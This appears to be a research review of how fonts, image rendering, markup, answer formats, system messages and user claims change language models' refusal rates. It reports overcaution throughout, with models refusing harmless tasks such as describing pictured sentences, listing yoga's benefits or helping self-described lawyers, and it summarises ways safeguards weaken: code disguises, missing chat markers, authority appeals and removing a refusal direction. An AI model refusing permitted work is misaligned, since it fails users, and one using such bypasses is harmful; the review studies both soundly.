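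Image size can distort a comparison between fonts. Monospaced text tends to take up more room because an "i" gets as much width as an "m". If the researcher crops each picture to fit its words, the monospaced pictures will be larger and will become more tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refuses more as a blank image grows, so the extra size could raise refusals by itself and look like an effect of the font. The researcher can avoid this problem by making every picture the same size. Qwen3-VL uses one token per 32-pixel square, so a picture of 1,024 by 512 pixels becomes 512 tokens, whatever the font. The letters should also have the same height in every font, and the lines should break at the same words.

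The model also has to be able to read every font. Researchers usually check this by asking it, in a separate conversation, to copy out the words in the picture. The comparison can then include only the prompts the model copied correctly in all the fonts.

Comparing one monospaced font with one proportional font wouldn't be enough. Courier New has thin strokes and heavy serifs, while Arial has neither, so a difference between them could come from the strokes and not the spacing. DejaVu Sans and DejaVu Sans Mono make a better pair because their letter shapes are much more alike, but a claim about monospaced fonts in general needs several fonts of each kind. With three of each, there are 20 ways to pick which three have the highest refusal rates. If the typeface made no difference, one kind would still have all three of the highest rates 2 times in 20, which is too often to count as good evidence.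 With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the chance falls to 2 in 70, or about 0.03.

Smaller effects take more prompts to detect. Suppose that switching to a monospaced font changes the model's response from compliance to refusal on 7.5% of prompts and from refusal to compliance on 2.5%, a net shift of five percentage points. An experiment needs a little over 300 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift with the McNemar test. It needs about 2,000 to detect a net shift of two points, with 6% of prompts changing one way and 4% the other.

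A test with 300 prompts and eight fonts would need 2,400 responses per model, plus the reading checks. Ren and colleagues prepared six times that many pictures for each model in DUAL-Bench, so a test of this size would be feasible. Adding harmful prompts would show whether the font changes refusal calibration or just makes the model more or less cautious overall.

### Fonts and the accuracy of answers

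Two studies of accuracy appear to disagree about whether fonts matter. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral 12B, on pictures of exam questions, maths problems and coding tasks. The pictures came in four styles: a standard font (Noto Sans Math), inverted colours, a monospaced font (DejaVu Sans Mono) and a handwriting font (Priestacy). Accuracy varied by as much as 47 percentage points depending on the style.

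Handwriting caused the largest losses, while the monospaced font caused "minimal harm". The main text doesn't name the model or task behind the 47-point figure. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do well with styles that are common in their training data and badly with unusual ones. This is plausible, but handwriting is also harder to read, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

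van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, found almost no effect of font. They rendered 1,085 multiple-choice exam questions in DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font, at three resolutions, and tested 15 models. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than two points between fonts. The exception was Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, which scored 5.3 points differently in DejaVu Sans and Courier New.

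Sun and colleagues think their results conflict with those of van Sprang and colleagues because they measured accuracy, while the earlier study measured consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when a question is typed and when it is shown as an image. This can't be the whole explanation, because van Sprang and colleagues also compared accuracy between fonts.

A better explanation is that the two studies counted different questions. Van Sprang and colleagues scored a model only on questions it had copied out correctly, while Sun and colleagues scored every question. Suppose a model gets 80% of typed questions right, and a handwriting font makes it misread 40 questions out of 100. It still gets 80% of the other 60 right, but only 20% of the ones it misread. Scoring every question, as Sun and colleagues did, would give 56%, a loss of 24 points. Scoring only the questions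 it read correctly, as Van Sprang and colleagues did, would give 80%, so the font would seem to have no effect.

The fonts also differed. Van Sprang and colleagues checked by eye that their three fonts were legible even at the lowest resolution, and Priestacy may be harder to read than their cursive font. Rescoring the handwriting results on only the questions each model could copy out would show how much of the loss comes from misreading.

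Size and resolution matter more than the choice between ordinary fonts. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the text perfectly from 94% of the pictures at 200 dots per inch, but from only 57% at 50 dots per inch. GPT-4o mini fell from 97% to 94% on the same pictures. One model can therefore misread a picture that another model and a person can read easily. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested type from 9 to 64 points and found that very small text hurt accuracy, text of 32 to 48 points usually helped, and larger text sometimes did slightly worse because it changed the layout.

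Van Sprang and colleagues also found that most models did better with coloured text than with black, especially red or yellow. This is odd, because yellow on white is hard for people to read. Each question appeared in one of six colours, so if the colours were evenly spread, each covered only about 180 questions. With so few, a gain of three or four points on a single model could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern across models.

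Monospaced type probably has little effect on accuracy when the text is legible, but it could still affect refusals. A plain white image contains nothing to misread, yet it made several models refuse far more often.

Showing text as a picture can also change how a model responds, even when it can read the words. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94% of the time when the problems were typed and 31% of the time when they were pictures. It could read the pictures, since it scored 95% when it first copied out the words and then answered the copy as typed text. The main difference was that it stopped working through the problems. Across the tasks that Sun and colleagues studied, its average response shrank from 618 characters for typed text to 32 for pictures. These tasks don't show whether pictures also make the model more likely to refuse, because they give it no reason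 to refuse.

Results from clean test images may also not hold for the scans and screenshots that people send. When Sun and colleagues asked about scientific papers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 64% of the questions correctly from images of the pages and only 30% from typed text. GPT-5.2 did worse with images on Wikipedia articles, scoring 98% with typed text and 72% with screenshots. For both the papers and the articles, accuracy was lower when the researchers replaced the real pages with artificial renderings of the same text.

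### Refusing to describe printed words

DUAL-Bench measures refusals to describe pictures of words, but not refusals of requests made in pictures. Ren and colleagues gave every model the same typed instruction, "Describe the image," with an image of a printed sentence. One version of the sentence was alarming, such as a question about making a bomb. The other version changed a word or two to make it harmless, such as a question about making a cake.

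The main test has 1,200 such pairs in 12 categories, from defamation to weapons. Each sentence appears in six versions, for a total of 14,400 pictures: the plain picture, four with a changed appearance (smaller type, rotated text, a photograph behind the words, or visual noise behind them), and a Chinese translation.

Describing a picture is harmless even when the words in it are alarming. The sentence about a bomb is a request for instructions but contains none, so a model that repeats it reveals nothing dangerous. Ren and colleagues think the ideal response is a description with a warning about the content, which they call a safe completion.

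Their refusal rate includes these safe completions, because the judge that they borrowed from OR-Bench counts a partial refusal as a refusal. Subtracting them, as they do themselves in a supplementary analysis, gives the last column below. The rates for nine of the 18 models, averaged over all six versions, were:

| Model | Harmless words: counted as refused | Alarming words: counted as refused | Alarming words: described with a warning | Alarming words: refused without a description |
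|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% | 18.1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% | 69.6% |

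Refusal rates varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 refused to describe about 70% of the alarming sentences, while GPT-5, which the same company released a few months later, refused fewer than 1%. GPT-5 Nano had a raw refusal rate of 14.5%, but in nearly all of those cases it described the picture and added a warning.

These rates show that some models refuse a harmless task because of the words in a picture, but not whether the picture itself matters, because Ren and colleagues never gave the models the same sentences as typed text. GPT-4.1 might refuse just as often if the prompt were "Describe this sentence" followed by the typed sentence. A typed version of the benchmark would be cheap to run and would show how much of the 70% is due to the words and how much is due to presenting them as an image.

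Changing the appearance of the same words changed how often GPT-4.1 refused. It refused to describe 79% of the alarming sentences in the plain pictures, 70% in smaller type, 64% when the text was rotated and 87% with visual noise behind it. With 1,200 pictures in each condition, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Ren and colleagues conclude from such results that models with high refusal rates are less stable. This is partly true, but part of the pattern arises because a low refusal rate can't fall far. GPT-5 refused about 3% of the alarming sentences in the plain pictures, so its rate couldn't have fallen by nine points as GPT-4.1's did. A fair comparison of stability would count how many individual sentences changed outcome in each direction.

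### Moral dilemmas, typed and drawn

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared typed questions with questions shown as images in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They generated thousands of variations on 23 moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Six models had to answer each question with only "yes" or "no".

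In the text condition, the model received a typed description of the dilemma. In the image condition, it received a picture containing the description and a video-game-style drawing of the scene. In the caption condition, the model first described the picture and copied out its words, then answered from that text.

The researchers noticed more refusals from the commercial models and published rates for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

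| Questions | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 dilemmas, with one trait of the characters varied (71,895 versions) | 1.06% | 1.03% | 0.51% |
| The trolley problem, with several traits varied (10,240 versions) | 0.55% | 0.91% | 0.06% |

Yang and colleagues describe Gemini's refusal rate as high with text and close to zero with images, and conclude that images tend to bypass the safety mechanisms that text triggers. The rates only weakly support this conclusion, because Gemini answered about 99% of the questions in every condition, so there were few refusals that images could have prevented.

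Small refusal rates can still differ reliably if the sample is large enough. If the model saw every version once in each condition, refusals fell from about 760 to 370 in the larger set and from about 56 to 6 in the trolley set. Chance would be very unlikely to produce either drop if the questions were independent, but they weren't, especially in the trolley set, which is a single dilemma with 2,048 casts of characters and five versions of each. If Gemini refused every version of certain casts, all 56 refusals could have come from 12 casts. The larger set covers many more situations and also shows a drop, so the decrease is probably real for this model and these dilemmas. The researchers don't give confidence intervals or say which dilemmas the refusals came from.

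Even a real decrease in refusals wouldn't show that pictures bypass a safeguard, because answering a hypothetical question about a trolley is usually acceptable. Some versions ask the model to choose between people by race or wealth, and refusing those is easier to defend. Without separate rates for these two kinds of question, the drop could mean fewer over-refusals, fewer justified refusals or some of each. When the researchers asked Gemini simple factual questions about the trolley pictures, such as how many characters they showed, it almost never refused in any condition.

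The picture also showed the characters and the scene, so the drawing could have changed the refusal rate even if rendering the text had no effect. A third condition, with only the description on a plain background, would have separated the two effects. The researchers had also set Google's adjustable safety filters to their most permissive setting, so the rates may differ in a product with the filters on.

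Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a poor guide to other models because a white image hardly changed its refusals. A model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose refusals changed a lot with the same image, might refuse dilemmas more often when they are shown as images of text than when they are typed.

Refusals of harmful requests also vary. Ren and colleagues note that in research on defeating safeguards, small visual changes can reverse a model's decision to refuse. In the blank-image tests, an image made some models stricter with harmful requests and others more lax.

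### Unread, refused or answered

A model that receives a request as a picture may fail to read it, read it and refuse, or read it and answer. A raw refusal rate may not separate these outcomes, which can make the font appear to have an effect when it has none.

Suppose a researcher renders 100 harmless prompts as images in very small type. The model can't read 30 of them. Of the 70 it can read, it refuses 21 and answers 49. When the same 100 prompts are typed as text, it refuses 30, made up of the same 21 and 9 of those it couldn't read as images. The small type therefore didn't change its decisions about the prompts it could read.

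Only a comparison of the 70 legible prompts gives the right answer, which is that small type made no difference, with 21 refusals in each format. Across all the prompts, the rate falls from 30% to 21% if the researcher counts only refusals on safety grounds, so small type seems to make the model more permissive. If a careless judge also counts replies such as "I can't make out the text" as refusals, the rate rises to 51% and the model seems much stricter.

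For harmless sentences in DUAL-Bench, Ren and colleagues count any failure to do the task as a refusal, including partial answers and replies that follow the wrong instruction. In one of their examples, the picture contained an instruction to create a conversation, and GPT-4.1 followed it instead of describing the picture. When the type became smaller, Llama 4 Scout's refusal rate on harmless sentences rose from 8% to 31%. Ren and colleagues say that mistakes of this kind explain most of Scout's poor score on these sentences. The 31% rate is therefore mainly evidence of such mistakes, not of refusals in the sense used here.

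Smaller type tended to have the opposite effect on alarming sentences. The refusal rate fell on 15 of the 18 models, slightly on some and by a lot on others. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 50% to 21%. Smaller words may seem less alarming to a model. Some of the fall could also come from models that couldn't read the words, since they can still describe black text on a white background, and a judge may accept that as an answer.

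Ren and colleagues checked legibility with Google's text-recognition software, which correctly read about 99% of the pictures. This shows that the words were readable in principle, but not that every model could read them, as the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini at low resolution makes clear. The benchmark also has an unexplained inconsistency in its results for smaller type. In a preliminary test of the picture changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on alarming sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.34 with smaller type, but in the main results it described 86% to 87% of them at both sizes.

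Asking each model to copy out the words is a better check, but a model can refuse that request too. Yang and colleagues compared each model's copy with the original text and counted a refusal to copy as a failure to read. GPT-4o mini's copies had a 99% match with the original text on the simplest set of dilemmas but only 67% on the trolley set, which mentions the characters' race and gender. The model may have had trouble reading those pictures, or it may have read them and declined to repeat them. Dropping every prompt with a bad copy could therefore discard the prompts that the model was most inclined to refuse.

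Researchers can test whether a borderline prompt is legible by asking the model to copy neutral sentences of the same length, rendered in the same font, size and colours. If the model copies those correctly but won't copy the borderline prompt, the failure is probably a refusal.

Recording the type of each refusal also helps. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of how models respond to pictures of people from different demographic groups, sorts refusals into empty responses, general disclaimers that leave the question unanswered, and explicit statements that the model won't answer. Two of the six models it tested refused often. Qwen2-VL mostly gave disclaimers, while Phi-3.5-Vision was more likely to refuse explicitly. A font experiment that counted only explicit refusals would miss most of Qwen2-VL's. The measured refusal rate would also rise if a change of font turned disclaimers into explicit refusals,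 even though the model was no less willing to answer.

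## Experiments on typed text: markup, special characters and answer formats

Small changes to typed text can alter what a model does. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the separators, spacing and capitals in prompts, and one Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, including misspellings, slang and other languages, and found that some of the rewrites greatly changed how often models complied.

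Neither study measured over-refusal, because Sclar and colleagues counted correct answers and every request in SORRY-Bench was unsafe. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) notes that much of the research on formatting still concerns accuracy, and that safety tests often report one overall refusal rate, which can hide the effect of small changes to a prompt. Later studies have measured refusals of harmless typed requests, but they mostly varied the answer format, the system message or what users said about themselves rather than the markup.

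### Presentation, context and task

SORRY-Bench rewrites requests in 20 ways, some of which change more than presentation. Misspelling a request changes only how it is written, while a persuasive rewrite also gives the model reasons to comply. On the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested this way, misspellings changed the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfilled by between −2 and +12 percentage points, and persuasive rewrites raised it by up to 67 points.

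One way to tell a change in formatting from a change in substance is to ask whether a sensible person could have a reason to treat the two versions of a prompt differently. Backticks around a question normally give no such reason. A statement that the user works for a court might, because a user's job can suggest why they are asking. An instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" changes the task, since it leaves no room to explain the answer or object to the question.

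Adding backticks to a request should not change how often a model refuses it, so either an increase or a decrease is a fault. Added context may justify a change, so it matters whether refusals went up or down. Restricting how the model can answer changes the task, so the difference between refusal rates with and without the restriction is weak evidence of how the model judges the request.

Some cases are awkward because formatting can carry useful information. Backticks around the word "kill" suggest that it is a computer command, and a message typed in capitals may suggest that the writer is angry.

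### Code formatting and capitals

No published experiment seems to have tested whether code formatting, Markdown, capitals or extra spaces make models refuse harmless requests. So there is no good evidence on whether putting backticks around a question triggers refusals, which is the simplest version of the complaint about monospace.

The closest evidence concerns harmful requests. In the blank-image study, disguising typed requests as computer code raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful answers from 17% to 63%. However, this disguise rewrites the request as a programming task, which changes it far more than markup does.

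Chat software normally adds hidden markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. When Xie and colleagues left these out, Llama 2 and Gemma models fulfilled 7 to 30 percentage points more of the unsafe requests, while Llama 3 models hardly changed. The affected models may have learned to refuse only in conversations that had the markers. Markup that adds nothing to a request can therefore affect refusals, at least on some older models. This result doesn't show that backticks have any effect or that harmless requests would be affected.

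The design of *Mood Matters* (2026) would suit the missing experiment. The paper takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and uses a model to write seven versions of each, varying the grammar but keeping the intent. An experiment on markup would be easier to set up, because a short script can add backticks, a code block or capitals without changing the words.

A test of backticks should also include a version with the text in ordinary quotation marks. If quotation marks raised refusals as much as backticks did, the cause couldn't be that the text looked like code. Either kind of mark might also lead a model to discuss the text instead of answering it, so the judge would need to count such replies separately.

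If three prompts flipped one way for every one that flipped the other, as in the font example, a test with 100 harmless prompts would have about an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 15 points. Detecting a five-point shift with the same probability would again take about 300 prompts.

The results might not carry over from one model to another. Sclar and colleagues tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median accuracy gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst format. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another. If the same is true of refusals, a test of backticks on one model would be weak evidence about other models.

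### Special letters and codes

Daniel and Pal (2024), in *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, tested models on more than 20 styled Unicode alphabets, including the monospaced one. They found that these alphabets generally made text harder for models to understand and weakened their safeguards. They also saw some over-refusal. Google's Gemma 7B refused to engage with a harmless question written in some of the alphabets, citing safety concerns. They didn't count these refusals or say which alphabets caused them. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

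A model that can't read a message may refuse it as a precaution or reply with nonsense. SORRY-Bench counts both as refusals, because it measures only whether the response helped with the unsafe request. When Xie and colleagues replaced the letters of each request with numeric character codes, seven of the eight models fulfilled at most 3% of the requests. Mistral 7B's fulfillment rate fell from 67% to zero, probably because it, like most of the models, no longer understood the requests. A test of monospaced Unicode letters, like a test of fonts in pictures, would need to check that the model can read the text.

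### Length and language

Special characters and markup also make a prompt longer, so length is another possible cause of refusals. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hateful language. The task is harmless even though the posts are offensive, so refusing it is an over-refusal. Refusal rates, which include replies that did the task but added a moral lecture, ranged from about 3% to 32% depending on the model and the collection of posts.

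Refused posts had much the same lengths as the collection as a whole. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B were slightly more likely to refuse short posts, and Mixtral slightly more likely to refuse long ones. Complicated grammar also made little difference. Content mattered more, and refused posts were generally more toxic than average. The proportion of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the whole collection. For posts about gender and sex, the ratio was 0.81.

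Short and long posts also differ in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. In the padding test on Qwen3-VL-8B, which kept each request the same, refusals did not rise. Together the two studies make length an unlikely explanation for most over-refusals, though neither tested the unusual tokens that styled letters produce.

Translation changes nearly every token while keeping the request. Im and colleagues translated a collection of English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back into English. Refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. They think models are less sensitive to hateful content in Chinese, and the translation may also have softened some of the posts. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at recognising a harmless task.

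### Restricting the answer

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 16 open models refused to label short texts. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, or how offensive it was. Most prompts asked for the label that one of 15 personas, such as a Black person, a Muslim or a woman, would choose.

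Each task had three wordings, each with three levels of restriction on the answer. The model could answer freely at the loosest level and had to give only the label at the middle level. The strictest level added an instruction to pick one of the listed options. The full test had about 127,000 prompts per model, all run at temperature 0.

On average, the models refused 1.4% of the prompts about logic, 5.6% about politeness and 14.7% about offensiveness. Five models accounted for most of the refusals, and the other 11 refused no more than about 6% on any task.

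| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness | Offensiveness, free answers | Offensiveness, restricted answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 30.1% | 76.5% | 60.9% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.6% | 35.7% | 87.4% | 74.3% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23.5% | 54.6% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.2% | 11.9% | 17.3% | 52.0% | about 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 7.7% | 13.2% | 39.7% | about 0% |

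The last column isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures. If the three levels of restriction were equally common, as the researchers intended, the overall rate is the average of the three levels' rates. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate is 23.45%, so the three rates add up to 70.35. Subtracting the 54.64 for free answers leaves 15.71 for the two restricted levels, an average of about 8% each.

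Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when they can answer freely, citing all five models as examples. The estimates support this for the three models other than Llama 2, and the effect is very large. Nearly all the refusals by Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B came from prompts that allowed a free answer. But the two Llama 2 models must have refused more often when the answer was restricted, since their refusal rates for free answers are below their overall rates.

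Restricting the answer format might reduce refusals because a model that has to give a label can refuse only by disobeying the instruction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares multiple-choice with open-ended questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also attributes the difference in refusals to the format rather than the subject.

Some of the difference could also come from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched the start of each response for phrases from a list, which included "No" followed by a comma or a full stop. At least some prompts were questions that began "Would a…", which a model could answer with "No," and then an explanation. This method would count that answer as a refusal. The mistake would be more common with free answers, because a model that gives only the label is unlikely to begin that way. The researchers didn't check the list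 against human judgments.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then compared how much each factor affected refusals. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt, which combined the wording with the level of restriction. They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor multiplies the odds of a refusal. The coefficient for offensiveness was 4.16, so asking about offensiveness instead of logic multiplied the odds by e^4.16, or about 64. The prompt had a much weaker effect.

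The answer format can matter for individual models despite its low ranking. The ranking depends on how much the refusal rate changes when one factor changes, averaged over everything else. Suppose that restricting the answer lowers refusals from 50% to zero on one model and raises them from zero to 50% on another. The average is 25% with or without the restriction, so the format appears to have no effect. Something like this happened with Llama 2 and the newer models. Many models and tasks also had almost no refusals, which reduces the average effect further.

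### Instructions in the system message

Weidener and colleagues tested how much their results on protein design depended on the system message. They gave five models 36 prompts under four alternatives to the original message, with five runs of each. One was to send no system message. Another told the model it was a senior researcher who should use professional judgment about risks. A third said the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, and the last told the model to refuse when in doubt.

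| Model | Original message | No message | Model is a senior researcher | User is a credentialed researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

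Across the four alternatives, the refusal rates of Anthropic's two models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Weidener and colleagues conclude that only Anthropic's models are stable. But most of the variation in the other models comes from the message that told them to refuse when in doubt, and a model that refuses more after this instruction is doing what the developer asked. Without that message, the refusal rates of Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro don't vary at all, and DeepSeek R1's varies by about 11 points.

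The overall refusal rates of Anthropic's models also could not change much, because both models refused all 24 prompts about riskier proteins under every message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the other 12 prompts, which were harmless, 41.7% of the time with the original message and 61.7% when the message vouched for the user. That is a rise of 20 points on the harmless prompts, but only 6.7 points across all 36. Opus 4.7 refused 83.3% of the harmless prompts with no system message and 100% when the message vouched for the user.

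The confidence intervals for Sonnet overlap (30.1% to 54.3% and 49.0% to 72.9%), though Weidener and colleagues say they don't and give this as one reason for considering the rise real. The rise is 12 extra refusals in 60 runs, which could come from just three prompts because each was run five times. Three prompts changing in the same direction give a McNemar p-value of 0.25, so the rise is weak evidence on its own.

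One of the judges labelled many long, substantial answers as non-responsive, so the researchers stopped counting that label as a refusal. If they had kept counting it, DeepSeek R1 with no system message would have appeared to refuse 93% of the time instead of 15%.

### Saying who is asking

Lawyers who can't send confidential files to an outside company may run a small model on their own computers. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts about subjects such as violence, sex and crime. They sent each prompt alone and then with an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked as legal counsel for a national supreme court. They also translated the prompts and the court statement into French and German.

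| Model | English, prompt alone | English, lawyer | English, court | French, alone → court | German, alone → court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 0.3% |

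The legal statements raised refusals on Llama, Gemma and Apertus in every comparison, and every increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen3 8B rarely refused anything. The paper's summary says that refusals rose by a factor of 2 to 20, but in English they rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 on the three affected models. The largest increase was on Apertus in French, by a factor of about 18.

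The effect also appeared with real documents. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Saying that the user worked for a court raised Llama's refusal rate from 19% to 69% in English, but only from 26% to 29% in German. Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1% to 19% in French. Gemma and Qwen almost never refused, with or without the statement.

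These results show that the added sentence caused the increase, but not whether its legal content was responsible, because Kucherenko and colleagues had no neutral sentence for comparison, such as "I am a baker". Even a bland instruction raised refusals on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an unrelated sentence might have some effect here too.

Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the legal statements and tested them on 200 prompts about sexual subjects. The new wording made almost no difference on Llama, but on Apertus it raised refusals from 34 to 57 for the lawyer statement and from 29 to 55 for the court statement. The researchers are right that both wordings produce more refusals than no statement, but on Apertus the choice of words also matters.

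If the legal content is responsible, the models are reacting in the wrong direction. Lawyers have ordinary professional reasons to ask about violence and crime, so a harmless question should seem less suspicious when a lawyer asks it. A model can't verify that the user is a lawyer and might reasonably ignore the claim, but that would leave the refusal rate unchanged. Some of the models might have been declining to give legal advice, which would be a different kind of policy refusal.

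Other attempts to reassure a model have also backfired. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an informal test posted online, asked four models to turn harmful queries into safe paraphrases. Adding “for AI safety research” increased refusals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did the task. Kucherenko and colleagues also cite a cybersecurity study in which telling models the work was authorised made them refuse more.

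Appeals to authority had the opposite effect on unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, where rewrites that invoked an authority raised compliance by 20 to 61 points on the eight models tested. A model with both tendencies would refuse more harmless requests and fulfil more harmful ones in response to the same kind of claim. But the SORRY-Bench models are older, and its rewrites were more elaborate than a one-line introduction, so it isn't clear that any single model has both faults.

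## Evidence from inside models about the causes

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They show that a white image or a sentence about the user's job can change how often a model refuses, but they don't show why. With an open model, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. No published study seems to have done this for fonts and refusals, but several have for answer formats and images, and their results make some explanations more likely than others.

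### The refusal direction

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer updates the token's activation, a list of numbers (often several thousand), and passes it to the next layer. Each activation can be treated as a point in space. If the points for harmful prompts are separate from those for harmless prompts, there is a direction from one group to the other.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the average activation on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones:

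r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

If an activation had only two numbers and the groups averaged (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), because the groups differ only in the first number. In a real model, each layer gives a different r. The researchers kept the one that affected refusals most while changing little else.

Adding the direction r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests that they normally refused. The direction therefore helps cause refusals in these models.

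The direction r may mix an estimate of harm with a tendency to refuse, because the two groups of prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in how often the models refuse them. Later research suggests that models represent harm and refusal separately. If a white image moves a harmless question along r, the change wouldn't show whether the model represents the question as more harmful or has only become more likely to refuse it.

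### When the answer must be a letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the refusal direction to study answer formats. The researchers took 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version of each by removing the four options and rewording the question where necessary. They gave both versions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

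Llama refused in about 10% of its responses to the open questions, and Qwen in 1%. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open form. They also picked the right letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused. Llama could therefore answer many of the questions it refused in open form.

The researchers used the tuned lens, which translates the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token, to see when each model settled on its reply. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 of Llama's 32, and between layers 22 and 25 of Qwen's 36. On open questions, the probability of a refusal rose slowly from about layer 11. The researchers measured this by the probability of a refusal's first word, which for Llama was "I". That word opened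 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of "I" stayed near zero at every layer.

Each format had its own lens, which weakens the comparison a little. The multiple-choice lens was trained on prompts that nearly always lead to a letter, so it may favour letters at every layer. This bias can't explain why the lens favours the correct letter, but it could hide a brief move towards refusal.

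The researchers also measured how closely each question's activation, h, lined up with the refusal direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

At layer 11 of Llama, harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. The open questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12, only about a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to the plainly harmful ones. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about a third as much, at 0.035 to 0.038, which is barely above the harmless prompts.

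Neither measurement establishes causation, so the researchers tested it by disabling attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters, using questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads from the same layers changed very little.

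This is good evidence that the letter-picking heads suppress some refusals, but the effect is small. When the prompt listed the options but didn't tell Llama to reply with only a letter, the probability of "I" on questions of this kind was about 0.5. Disabling the heads restored roughly a tenth of that probability.

The researchers limit their causal claim to Llama 3.1 8B because the result didn't hold on Qwen, where disabling heads barely affected the letter and refusals didn't return. Qwen also refused so few open questions that its comparison with the refusal direction rests on 67 of them, and the difference between formats was weak. The researchers don't know whether larger models work the same way.

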